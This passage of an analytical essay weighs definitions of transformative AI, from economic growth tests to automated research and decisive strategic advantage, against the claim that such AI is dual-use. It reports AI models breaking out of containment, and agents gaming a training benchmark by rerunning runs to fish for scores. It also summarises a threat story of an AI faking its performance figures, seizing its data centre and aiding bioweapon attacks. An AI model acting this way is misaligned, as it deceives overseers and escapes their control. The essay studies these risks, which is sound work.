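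Cotra added that the software must cause this acceleration *assuming* people use it everywhere it would be profitable. This addresses a problem with effect definitions, under which the same AI can count as transformative in a country that adopts it but not in one that doesn't. Under Cotra's definition, it counts in both if full adoption would have produced the growth. However, growth statistics alone can't show whether an AI meets this definition. If the economy grows by 3%, the AI may be too weak, or companies may not have used it yet.

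Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, summarized Cotra's definition as AI that drives growth of about 20–30% a year. The summary omits her condition about how widely the AI is used, so a powerful AI that regulators kept out of most industries would not qualify.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a version of the test that a statistician could apply, in which world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. The comparison with the previous peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and output rebounded to 80 the next year, growth that year would be 33%, but output would still be below the old peak. Unlike Cotra's test, this one also requires an acceleration that statistical agencies can measure.

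Davidson wrote the report partly to find out whether economics rules out 30% annual growth. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, greater output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year.

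AI could restart the loop if people could use output to buy more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas. Davidson found this plausible but far from certain. In a survey the report cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. But nobody had asked them about advanced AI or shown them the long-run acceleration of growth.

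The most useful part of the argument for the dual-use claim is its premise that AI has to substitute very effectively for people both in producing goods and in research. A chatbot that made every office a little more efficient would not be enough. So a definition that requires 30% growth also indirectly requires a wide range of abilities, even though it doesn't list any.

### Three to five times normal productivity growth

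The next influential test set a far lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity by at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. The rise presumably has to last, since productivity growth could triple in a single good year after a recession, even without AI.

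"At least 3 to 5 times" is a range, so an AI that quadrupled productivity growth would meet a threshold of 3 but not 5. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had said that no single indicator need have a sharp threshold, and had proposed watching many indicators together, including wages, energy use and interest rates.

To compare this test with Cotra's, one has to turn productivity growth into growth in output. Suppose capital (machines, buildings and so on) earns a third of all income, so that increasing capital by 1% raises output by about a third of 1%. Growth in output per person then equals productivity growth plus a third of the growth in capital per person. In the long run, capital per person grows as fast as output per person. Calling that common rate *g*,

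*g* = productivity growth + *g*/3, so *g* = 1.5 × productivity growth.

If total factor productivity has historically grown by 1% a year, output per person has grown by 1.5%. Tripling productivity growth would raise growth in output per person to 4.5%, and multiplying productivity growth by five would raise it to 7.5%. Population growth would make total output grow slightly faster, but still well below 20% a year.

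| Case | Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, ordinary growth | 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 2025 test, lower end (per person) | 4.5% | 16 years | 3.0 |
| 2025 test, upper end (per person) | 7.5% | 10 years | 6.1 |
| Cotra's test, lower end | 20% | 4 years | 95 |
| Cotra's test, upper end | 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

An economy growing at the top rate in the 2025 range would be about six times its present size after 25 years, while one growing at the top rate in Cotra's range would be about 700 times its present size. Using "transformative" for the AI in both cases hides this difference.

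The gap is smaller if AI replaces workers on a large scale. The capital share of one third describes an economy in which people still do most of the work. If AI took over enough of it for capital to earn 90% of income, then by the same reasoning output would grow ten times as fast as productivity in the long run. If productivity grew by 3%, output would grow by 30%, enough to pass both tests. This is a version of Davidson's feedback loop, in which more output buys more machines, which produce more output.

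The 2025 definition doesn't require nearly that much replacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name several ways AI might raise productivity, including new products, much more abundant cognitive labour, and new kinds of organisations. AI that helped people work in better-run companies could qualify, but it would fail Karnofsky's requirement that AI do the work unaided.

### How much work each growth test implies

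A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much work AI would have to take over to pass each test. In the model, labour is the only input and every product needs a fixed mix of tasks. If AI does a share *x* of the work for free, people can spend all their time on the rest, and output rises to 1/(1 − *x*) times its old level. Automating half the work doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten.

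Suppose growth has to stay at the required rate for ten years and AI causes all of the increase over normal growth. For the 2025 test, productivity would have to grow by 3–5% a year instead of 1%. AI would need to take over about 18% of the work to reach the lower end and 32% to reach the upper. For Cotra's test, where growth rises from 3% to 20–30% a year, AI would need to take over about 78% to 90% of the work.

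The model leaves out machines, materials and the possibility that AI speeds up research, which could produce growth from a smaller set of tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on a 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues, assumes that AI does only 20% of the tasks in every sector, including research, and considers the feedback loops that could result. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), however, automating AI research would lead to explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

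Even so, the model helps explain why the two tests have different implications for danger. AI could pass the 2025 test for a decade while more than two-thirds of human work remained beyond it, and the dangerous tasks could all be in that remainder. If AI passed Cotra's test without a large boost from research, much less work would remain beyond it. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a related reason to expect this, from the economist Ben Jones. He argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption hold back innovation even when intelligence is unlimited, so it matters more that AI can do a broad range of tasks than that it is superhuman at a few.

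In this model, automating half of all work over 20 years would double output, adding about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. That would be remarkable, but far short of a tenfold acceleration. AI can therefore be transformative by Gruetzemacher's definition but not by Cotra's.

### Growth without AI, and AI without growth

In a 2021 series of posts on forecasting, Karnofsky mostly used a simpler definition, AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and linked to Cotra's report for a fuller one. One commenter found the simple definition far too vague and also objected at length to the fuller ones, starting with the comparison to the industrial revolution. World output almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, but it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, the age of the computer, so perhaps software had already brought about a transition on that scale. Requiring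 a tenfold acceleration in growth avoids this problem, because thirtyfold growth over 80 years is only a little over 4% a year.

But the commenter thought the growth test had problems too, because it is hard to say when software *causes* an acceleration. If growth rose tenfold while software remained the same fraction of the economy, as one of several essential things, it isn't clear whether that software would be transformative. Historians have the same difficulty with the industrial revolution, which had many causes.

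Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has a partial answer. Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, and sees only a few other possible causes of a great acceleration, such as radical biotechnology. If growth took off and no other cause was apparent, it would be reasonable to attribute most of the acceleration to AI. That seems right for a jump to 30%, which hardly anything else could explain. It is less convincing for a tripling of productivity growth, because better education, cheap energy and new management methods could each explain part of the rise. And if AI designed the biotechnology, the two explanations would be hard to separate.

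The more serious objection is that AI could change the future completely while growth remained ordinary. The commenter imagined the world economy growing by just 1% a year for another 150 years, which would make it about four and a half times as large. Meanwhile, AI could gradually move society away from the values people hold now, or lock in a set of values that nobody could later change. For people worried about AI, this could be as bad as a sudden takeover, but the AI would not qualify as transformative under the growth test.

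Karnofsky agreed that the term was too vague to give to professional forecasters. He still thought it pointed at something important, and said he hadn't found a better way to do so. He also noted that a footnote in Cotra's report allows for AI to be transformative even if growth doesn't behave as described. The commenter was unconvinced, and asked why anyone should forecast when transformative AI will arrive if the concept is unsuitable for forecasting questions.

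The reply is reasonable if the number is only meant to give a sense of scale, but the reply weakens any argument that uses the number to support the dual-use claim. The strict test supports that claim because so much growth would require a wide range of abilities. Once AI can also qualify in other ways, it no longer needs that range, and the argument has to be made separately for each kind of AI that the footnote allows.

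### Why the statistics come late

Previous technologies took decades to show up in economic figures. As Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* recounts, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to arrive. Steam added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and then 0.38% a year for another 20 in the mid-nineteenth century. If AI did the same today, productivity growth would rise from 1% to about 1.4% a year. The 2025 test requires 3–5%, so a technology that contributed as much as steam could still fail it.

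One reason for the delay is that companies first have to reorganise and train people. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, because the spending comes early and the measured gains come later. Some gains may never appear in the figures. In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues describe, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that gross domestic product misses free digital services and quality improvements in personalised ones.

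Physical limits can also keep growth low while AI becomes very capable. In the model behind Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same. Davidson warns that AI may develop dangerous abilities long before its economic effects appear. In his most extreme example, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned AI suddenly takes power by force, so growth figures would show nothing unusual beforehand.

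Growth figures are also a poor measure of strategic impact. Davidson uses them partly because national output tends to go with military power and technological progress. That link holds over long periods but wouldn't help much in judging a sudden change. Statisticians usually value public services by what they cost, so AI that made an army twice as effective on the same budget might not change measured output. An AI that helped a small group make a pathogen would have no noticeable effect on output until the attack reduced it.

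A test based on expectations might give more warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest watching interest rates and share prices, which can move when investors expect faster growth. But investors would be betting on profits, and an AI could be dangerous without being especially profitable. The same three economists, without waiting for productivity growth to triple, helped organise a statement that calls for urgent preparation for radically more powerful AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published it in July, and its signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates.

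### Ability and adoption

Estimates of how much work AI could affect are already large. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) examined over 18,000 tasks. They estimated, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, that OpenAI's GPT-4 would significantly affect at least half of the tasks in 19% of American jobs, and at least a tenth of the tasks in 80%. But a lawyer who drafts a contract faster with AI is still doing the task, so these figures don't show how close AI is to replacing people in half of all work. Economists also disagree about how AI will affect growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's modest near-term estimates of productivity gains with models in which extensive automation changes the pattern of growth.

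A definition could set a standard for whole occupations instead of using growth statistics or the share of work automated. For example, it could count AI as transformative once AI can outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

This definition would measure capability, so slow adoption couldn't delay the point at which AI met it. The dual-use claim would also follow quite easily, because computer security and military planning are both mainly non-physical occupations, and an AI better than nine-tenths of the professionals in both could do serious harm. But the word "every" makes the standard very demanding, since a single occupation in which AI lagged could keep it from qualifying for years. AI might be able to do half of all work, or become dangerous, long before it met the definition.

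Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI's economic effects will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They compare AI with electricity and distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful applications, and adopting those applications. Methods can improve quickly without applications being adopted quickly.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, growth statistics mostly measure how quickly institutions adapt, and an ordinary growth rate is no evidence that AI lacks transformative abilities.

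Slow adoption isn't evidence that AI lacks dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, buy new systems and retrain its staff, whereas someone using AI to break into the hospital's computers can skip those steps. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models broke into another company's systems. Attackers have organisational problems of their own, especially when they need a laboratory, so slow adoption may delay some harms too, but it will probably delay most of the benefits for longer.

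### Why routine work is not enough

AI could satisfy Karnofsky's jobs branch, and some of the newer tests, by doing routine work. AI that did 50% of paid work by handling invoices, customer enquiries, driving and warehouse work would be transformative by the 2019 definition, and by the 2025 one if productivity grew fast enough. It could do this work without being able to plan an attack. Even Barnett and Gillen, who expect AI capable of large-scale research to be catastrophic, concede that some useful AI could be safe.

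The rise of general models makes such harmless AI less likely, but companies could still process invoices with a small model that has no knowledge of chemistry. Whether they would depends on how much more separate models cost and whether anyone requires them.

AI could also be dangerous without specialist knowledge of, say, weapons. If the same AI drove the lorries, ran the warehouses and handled the payments, it could cause a catastrophe in which people starve, either by stopping work or by doing it badly everywhere at once. This is probably the best argument that AI doing routine work on a large enough scale must be dangerous. But it depends on how much of the work relies on one system and whether people could take over again. A thousand unrelated programs could do the same share of the work and be unlikely to fail together.

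## From 2021: automated scientific research

Growth statistics are published late and are a poor guide to what an AI can do, so Karnofsky turned to the kind of work that might produce the growth. In August 2021, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he described AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

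PASTA resembles the science branch of his 2016 definition but does not require the AI's inventions to cause a new industrial revolution. It defines AI by capability, so testers could apply it before the world had changed. It is also meant to be narrower than artificial general intelligence, and it can be one system or several.

### Why automated research might be enough

Karnofsky argues that a shortage of minds limits research. Computers already help, but they can't do everything required to have new ideas and to get themselves copied more efficiently, so the pace still depends on people. PASTA would remove that limit. It could copy itself, run the copies at different speeds, and have some of them work on cheaper ways of making more. This is the loop in Davidson's growth model, with AI researchers in place of a growing population.

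Karnofsky expected explosive progress even if PASTA systems were only as good as people at making more PASTA, so the argument doesn't require superintelligence. He also thought the systems might improve their own minds and set off an "intelligence explosion".

He thought PASTA could also be dangerous. It could lead to devastating bioweapons or robot armies. People might use these for their own purposes, or PASTA might manipulate people into using them for its purposes. An AI could acquire its own purposes by accident. In one of his examples, a system does well in training whenever its work gives it control of more electric power, and it ends up seeking electric power for its own sake.

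The misuse version of the dual-use claim follows almost directly from the definition. Designing a weapon is a technological advance, so an AI that could automate every activity behind technological advances could automate weapon design. Some doubt remains because the definition doesn't specify which fields the AI must cover. An AI that automated materials science and computing but not biology might still speed up technology as a whole.

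The danger from PASTA would also depend on how developers built it. Karnofsky imagined separate AIs for writing papers, criticising blueprints and judging whether an idea is original, with "manager" AIs to allocate the work. He also imagined an AI that first acquires general abilities, such as learning from textbooks, and then learns science as a student does. Developers could keep weapons work out of a team of specialists by never training one to do it, but an AI of the second kind could learn it from a textbook.

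### How much faster?

The commenter who had objected to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI pointed out that the definition of PASTA didn't specify how much it would speed up science, though parts of the series seemed to assume an enormous speedup. Automation could also be gradual. Computers already do most of the calculating and illustrating that scientists once did by hand, but that did not cause an explosion in scientific progress. Going from 90% to 99% automation might take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate.

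Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been. He admitted that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven. He believed it because of the feedback loop, projections of growth if population no longer limited it, and the large changes particular technologies could bring.

Applied to research, the simple model used above for output as a whole implies that automating 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast, so the commenter's step is another tenfold increase. Spread over 50 years, that increase would be less than 5% a year, which might look fairly ordinary, compared with 58% a year if it took five years.

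The definition doesn't settle which of these happens, so the commenter has a point. But once automation reaches 100%, however slowly, people no longer limit the pace. The limits are then the supply of chips, the time experiments take and the cost of running each copy. PASTA has no condition on cost, so an AI that matched a good scientist but cost a thousand times as much to run as the scientist's salary would qualify, yet change very little.

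Estimates of the speed-up vary widely, even for AI research alone. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) mentions research, based on interviews with people in the field, that puts the speed-up at between two and twenty times. It also reports Davidson's suggestion of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

### Hard tasks

In January 2024 Barnett and Gillen, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a specific number. They also tried to derive the danger from the nature of the work, which Karnofsky had not done.

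Barnett and Gillen count an AI as "doing" research if it makes people obsolete at it, or at least speeds them up dramatically, for example by 30 times. If a project that used to take 30 months takes one month with AI, people are doing about a thirtieth of the old work and the AI is doing the other 97%. They add that such an AI could very likely do effectively all of it. That last step is a guess, because people might still be doing the remaining 3% because AI is bad at it. The arithmetic also assumes that AI speeds up research by taking over people's work, but a tool can speed up research without doing that, as a better microscope does in biology.

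The work they have in mind is a "hard task", which has four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Curing cancer as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Large search space | Success takes many actions, and very few of the possible sequences work | Almost every treatment one could try would fail |
| Outcome-oriented | People can describe success but not the steps that lead to it | Remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed |
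| Novel | The AI has to do things it wasn't trained to do | It would need methods and facts that nobody has discovered yet |
| Diverse | The obstacles call for a wide range of skills | It would have to judge messy data, design experiments and much else |

"Hard" in this sense doesn't mean difficult for a person. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers in one's head is difficult, for example, but the steps are easy to write down. Baking a cake is more outcome-oriented without a recipe than with one. Barnett and Gillen's examples of the right scale include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

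### From hard tasks to the pursuit of outcomes

Suppose an AI has to build a fusion rocket. If the steel fails a test, the AI has to negotiate with the supplier or find another one. Its developers can't give it a stored response to every such obstacle, because there are too many and some will be of a new kind. It is much easier for the AI to work out a response when the obstacle appears. To do that, it needs some way to recognise which actions lead to a working rocket.

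Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI able to do hard tasks will behave, at least approximately, as if it chooses its actions to bring about an outcome. They call this approximate consequentialism. They claim only that the AI does this well enough to finish hard tasks, not that it does it perfectly or will use any means necessary.

They make the idea more exact with mutual information, *MI*, which measures how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the state of the world some time later, and *g* whether the AI has achieved its goal. The goal is about outcomes if

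*MI*(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a small number. In other words, once an observer knows how the world turned out, knowing what the AI did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. "Produce a working rocket" meets this condition. "Never lie to a supplier" doesn't, because nobody can tell from the finished rocket whether the AI lied. Barnett and Gillen call rules of the second sort constraints, and they expect real AIs to have both, much as a chess player wants checkmate and sticks to legal moves.

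They doubt that simple constraints will hold, though. An AI with a rule against false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to mention, and a search that is good at finding ways to reach an outcome will tend to find such loopholes.

The next step is to infer by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind, including one its developers put there on purpose. Such an obstacle might be a locked-down computer network or a person trying to switch the AI off.

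A lot depends on what counts as the same kind. Ross King, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that nature is honest. Experiments can be noisy and confusing, but the physical world doesn't try to deceive scientists, whereas people in business, politics and war often try to deceive each other. An AI's success on a hundred metallurgy problems is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against opponents who change their plans in response. Barnett and Gillen mention opponents as a source of new obstacles, but curing cancer could involve very few opponents.

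Their point about learning is harder to answer. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do calculations, because the mathematics they needed did not exist. An AI in that position would have to notice what it lacked and acquire it. People could decide what it was allowed to learn, but they would first have to understand the problem about as well as the AI did, which would slow the work a great deal. So an AI that began with a score of 9 in biology and 2 in planning, the invented counterexample given earlier to the dual-use claim, might get better at planning if its project required it.

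### From the pursuit of outcomes to catastrophe

An AI that pursues outcomes still has to pursue bad ones, and be able to reach them, before it causes a catastrophe.

Barnett and Gillen expect AI to develop bad goals because developers train it by rewarding and correcting its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and penalise it for stealing. Its goal might become to make money honestly. Or its goal might be just to make money, and it might separately learn to reject actions that look like stealing. The two AIs act alike until the second finds that it could pay somebody else to steal.

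Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so an AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to disempower people. Barnett and Gillen argue briefly that it could do so. With moderate freedom, they say, the AI could copy itself and do research to improve its abilities, then take whatever route to power looked most likely to work. In one story, it gains control of its data centre, fakes its performance figures, and later helps terrorist groups release biological weapons around the world. They say such stories are too specific to be accurate.

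| Step | How they support it |
|---|---|
| People will try to use powerful AI for hard tasks | Assumed |
| Large-scale science is a hard task | Argued from historical examples |
| Doing hard tasks takes robust pursuit of outcomes | Argued from the cost of preparing for every obstacle |
| The AI can also overcome obstacles meant to stop it | Argued by induction, assuming they are similar enough |
| Current training leaves the AI's goals imprecise | Argued at length, with several mechanisms |
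| A misaligned AI could defeat humanity if given moderate freedom | Mostly asserted, with a sketch of how |

The dual-use claim depends on the last step, which has the least support, but not on the step about goals, because the claim is about ability. The risk of misuse can be argued more directly. One of their own examples of a hard task is the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, so an AI that could do *every* hard task could do a very dangerous one. But that assumes much more than an AI that can do one hard task, such as curing cancer.

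Barnett and Gillen are fairly confident about most of their individual claims but think some sections probably contain mistakes, which could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically. They concede that some economically useful tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, lack some of the four properties, and that an AI could easily be both safe and able to do them. But they say such an AI couldn't greatly speed up research, because it would lack skills like designing new experiments and inventing concepts to fit a problem.

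This concession greatly weakens the dual-use claim if AI counts as transformative for doing half of all paid work, since much of that work is routine. It doesn't weaken the claim at all if transformative AI means PASTA, which has to do the research.

The example of coding is out of date, though. Programming agents in 2026 can do far more than write simple code. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but the models overcame a barrier built to contain them. At the time, leading models still could not carry out open-ended research, according to the tests described below.

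### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has since done something very like one of the tasks on Barnett and Gillen's list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

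The month before, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of heavy computing for each.

The Riemann hypothesis clearly has a large search space, since mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than a century and a half. Proving it is also about as outcome-oriented as a task can be, because the conjecture specifies exactly what has to be proved and nobody knew how to do it. The proof was also new, though some of the novelty presumably came from Alpöge.

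It is less clear that the task was diverse. The proof may have required many kinds of mathematics, but Claude didn't have to run a laboratory or deal with a steel supplier. If proving Fermat's Last Theorem counts as a hard task, so does this, but it would be more natural to say that both are much less diverse than the Apollo programme, and so weaker examples than Barnett and Gillen supposed. They also expected hard tasks to take a long time, and OpenAI's three hours per problem doesn't fit that expectation well.

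By their definition, a powerful AI does hard tasks autonomously. We can't tell from Alpöge's account whether Claude's share of the task was 97% or something lower, so it is unclear whether Claude "did" the task in their sense.

Barnett and Gillen predict catastrophe only from an AI that is misaligned and has some freedom to act, so the fact that nothing terrible followed from the proof doesn't refute them. But because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, an AI could in principle have searched for one without knowing anything about people, viruses or computer security. So the ability to do a task with a huge search space and a novel solution doesn't logically imply dangerous abilities. This isn't a direct counterexample to the dual-use claim, because proving one theorem, even that one, doesn't transform the world.

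The AI was Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about biology, not the proof-only AI from Yudkowsky and Soares's "shell game". Mathematical skill isn't entirely harmless either, since AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography through their research. The proof therefore counts against the dual-use claim if that claim covers every possible AI, but hardly at all if it covers only AI that current methods produce.

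### Research without a proof checker

Most tests of open-ended research focus on research into AI itself. Systems that succeeded at this would help build better AI, which is why Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this ability.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation", the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

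The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas much like the human authors', but abandoned them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious aims. AI reviewers criticised the drafts in every round, often for the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

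An AI that robustly pursued an outcome would not stop working on a paper that fell short of its own standard while it still had money left. These agents lacked the persistence and flexibility that Barnett and Gillen consider necessary for hard tasks, and they failed. This supports that part of the argument only mildly, because there were just two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, are known for their position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they conducted the study.

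Kirgis and colleagues distinguish open-ended research from "verifiable" tasks, in which a program scores the result and the agent tries to raise the score. A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI cannot do all research that has a score.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but no internet access, to invent a better way of improving a model after its main training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded out-of-scope gains. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

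Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper did better but still didn't match it. So the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea as well as having it.

This task had a much worse measure of success than Lean provides, because a proof either passes or fails, while a training run's result is expensive to get and depends partly on luck. Neither model was good enough yet to do the research, but both exploited the luck by repeating nearly identical runs until they got a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but it is a small example of a problem that worries Barnett and Gillen, in which an AI satisfies the measure of success but misses its purpose.

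Companies report more progress than these tests show, though mostly on other parts of the work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's data showed agents doing more at every stage of research, but they still rarely did high-level planning. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a task with a clear score and found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

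Anthropic makes a stronger claim, according to The Decoder: that Claude can handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This resembles Barnett and Gillen's 97%, but counting decisions gives the choice of a research programme the same weight as the choice of the next experiment, and the few decisions left to people may matter most. The writer of the newsletter Import AI, who is very confident that AI will keep getting better at engineering, concedes that there is little evidence that it produces insights that change a field.

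### Google DeepMind's pace

If AI were speeding up research as much as these definitions require, the companies that use it most should be doing research faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was taking over some components of the work.

The Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of Google's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed work from a person. People chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training. An internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The later rate was about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

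Even if the difference were real, it would be tiny compared with a 30-fold speed-up. In the simple model used above, research that goes 1.3 times as fast corresponds to AI taking over only 23% of the work. An AI can evidently write three-quarters of the code without doing three-quarters of the research. AI as Normal Technology explains this sort of result with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 75% of the work a hundred times faster and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go less than four times as fast.

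Google's leaders have sounded more excited than the report. At about the same time, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. At the end of November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called this a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

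Both the report and the remarks could be accurate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need a lot of AI help just to keep a steady pace. Things may also have changed since October. But the report drew on an index, while the remarks are the judgements of people with a product to promote, so the index deserves more weight for now, though perhaps not for long. iXBT also mentions a survey in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

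### One capability or several

The results of 2026 suggest that AI can do some parts of science but not others. The same generation of models could help to settle the most famous problem in mathematics but could not tell when a research project had reached a dead end. Rating AI on separate research tasks therefore seems better than giving a yes or no to whether it "can do science". Epoch AI has done this for research at an AI company, which it divided into six categories and over sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

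King thinks machines can already do the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is to combine them. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues described in 2009, combined them in one small field. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to revise them. Today's general models cover far more subjects than Adam did, but they don't reliably complete this whole cycle.

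"Can do science" covers several capabilities, and the dual-use claim depends on which of them a dangerous task needs. Making a known weapon mostly takes existing knowledge and patient troubleshooting, which is closer to the engineering agents already do than to the judgement they lack. AI could therefore give dangerous help well before PASTA exists, and PASTA would almost certainly be able to give it too.

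An AI acting alone against people would also have to drop failing plans, recover from setbacks and manage its resources over months, all of which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. The ability they lack for science therefore looks much the same as the one they would need to be dangerous in this way. If so, developers who train agents to finish open-ended research will also be training much of what Barnett and Gillen fear, whatever the research is about. They could avoid that by building AI that supplies proofs, code or protein structures while people choose the direction and decide when to give up. Such AI might speed up science a good deal without being PASTA.

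## From 2022: the power to defeat rivals or humanity

PASTA would be transformative because of what it could discover. Under other definitions, AI is transformative if it is powerful enough to determine who controls the future. Calling an AI "transformative" in this sense comes close to implying that it is dangerous, since an AI that could overrule everyone on Earth could presumably also harm them.

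The main term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project or an AI has one if its technological and other advantages are large enough for it to dominate the world completely. The advantage is relative, so an AI might give its owner one only until rivals have something similar.

If transformative AI means AI that could gain such an advantage, the dual-use claim is true almost by definition. World domination could be a catastrophe whoever achieved it, so the task that makes the AI transformative is also dangerous. The part of Karnofsky's 2016 definition that covers autonomous weapons has the same problem.

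### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky wanted a word for what a good outcome would require. He wrote most of the AI alignment material on Arbital, a reference website, between 2015 and 2017. According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, researchers first called an event "pivotal" if it would make a large difference, good or bad, a billion years later, so an AI turning everything within reach into paperclips counted. By late 2021 they had narrowed the word to events that secure a good outcome or make one far more likely, and they called the bad events existential catastrophes.

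An AI could qualify under the old meaning just by being able to destroy the world. The new meaning requires it to be able to do something very good, which leaves open whether it must also be able to do harm.

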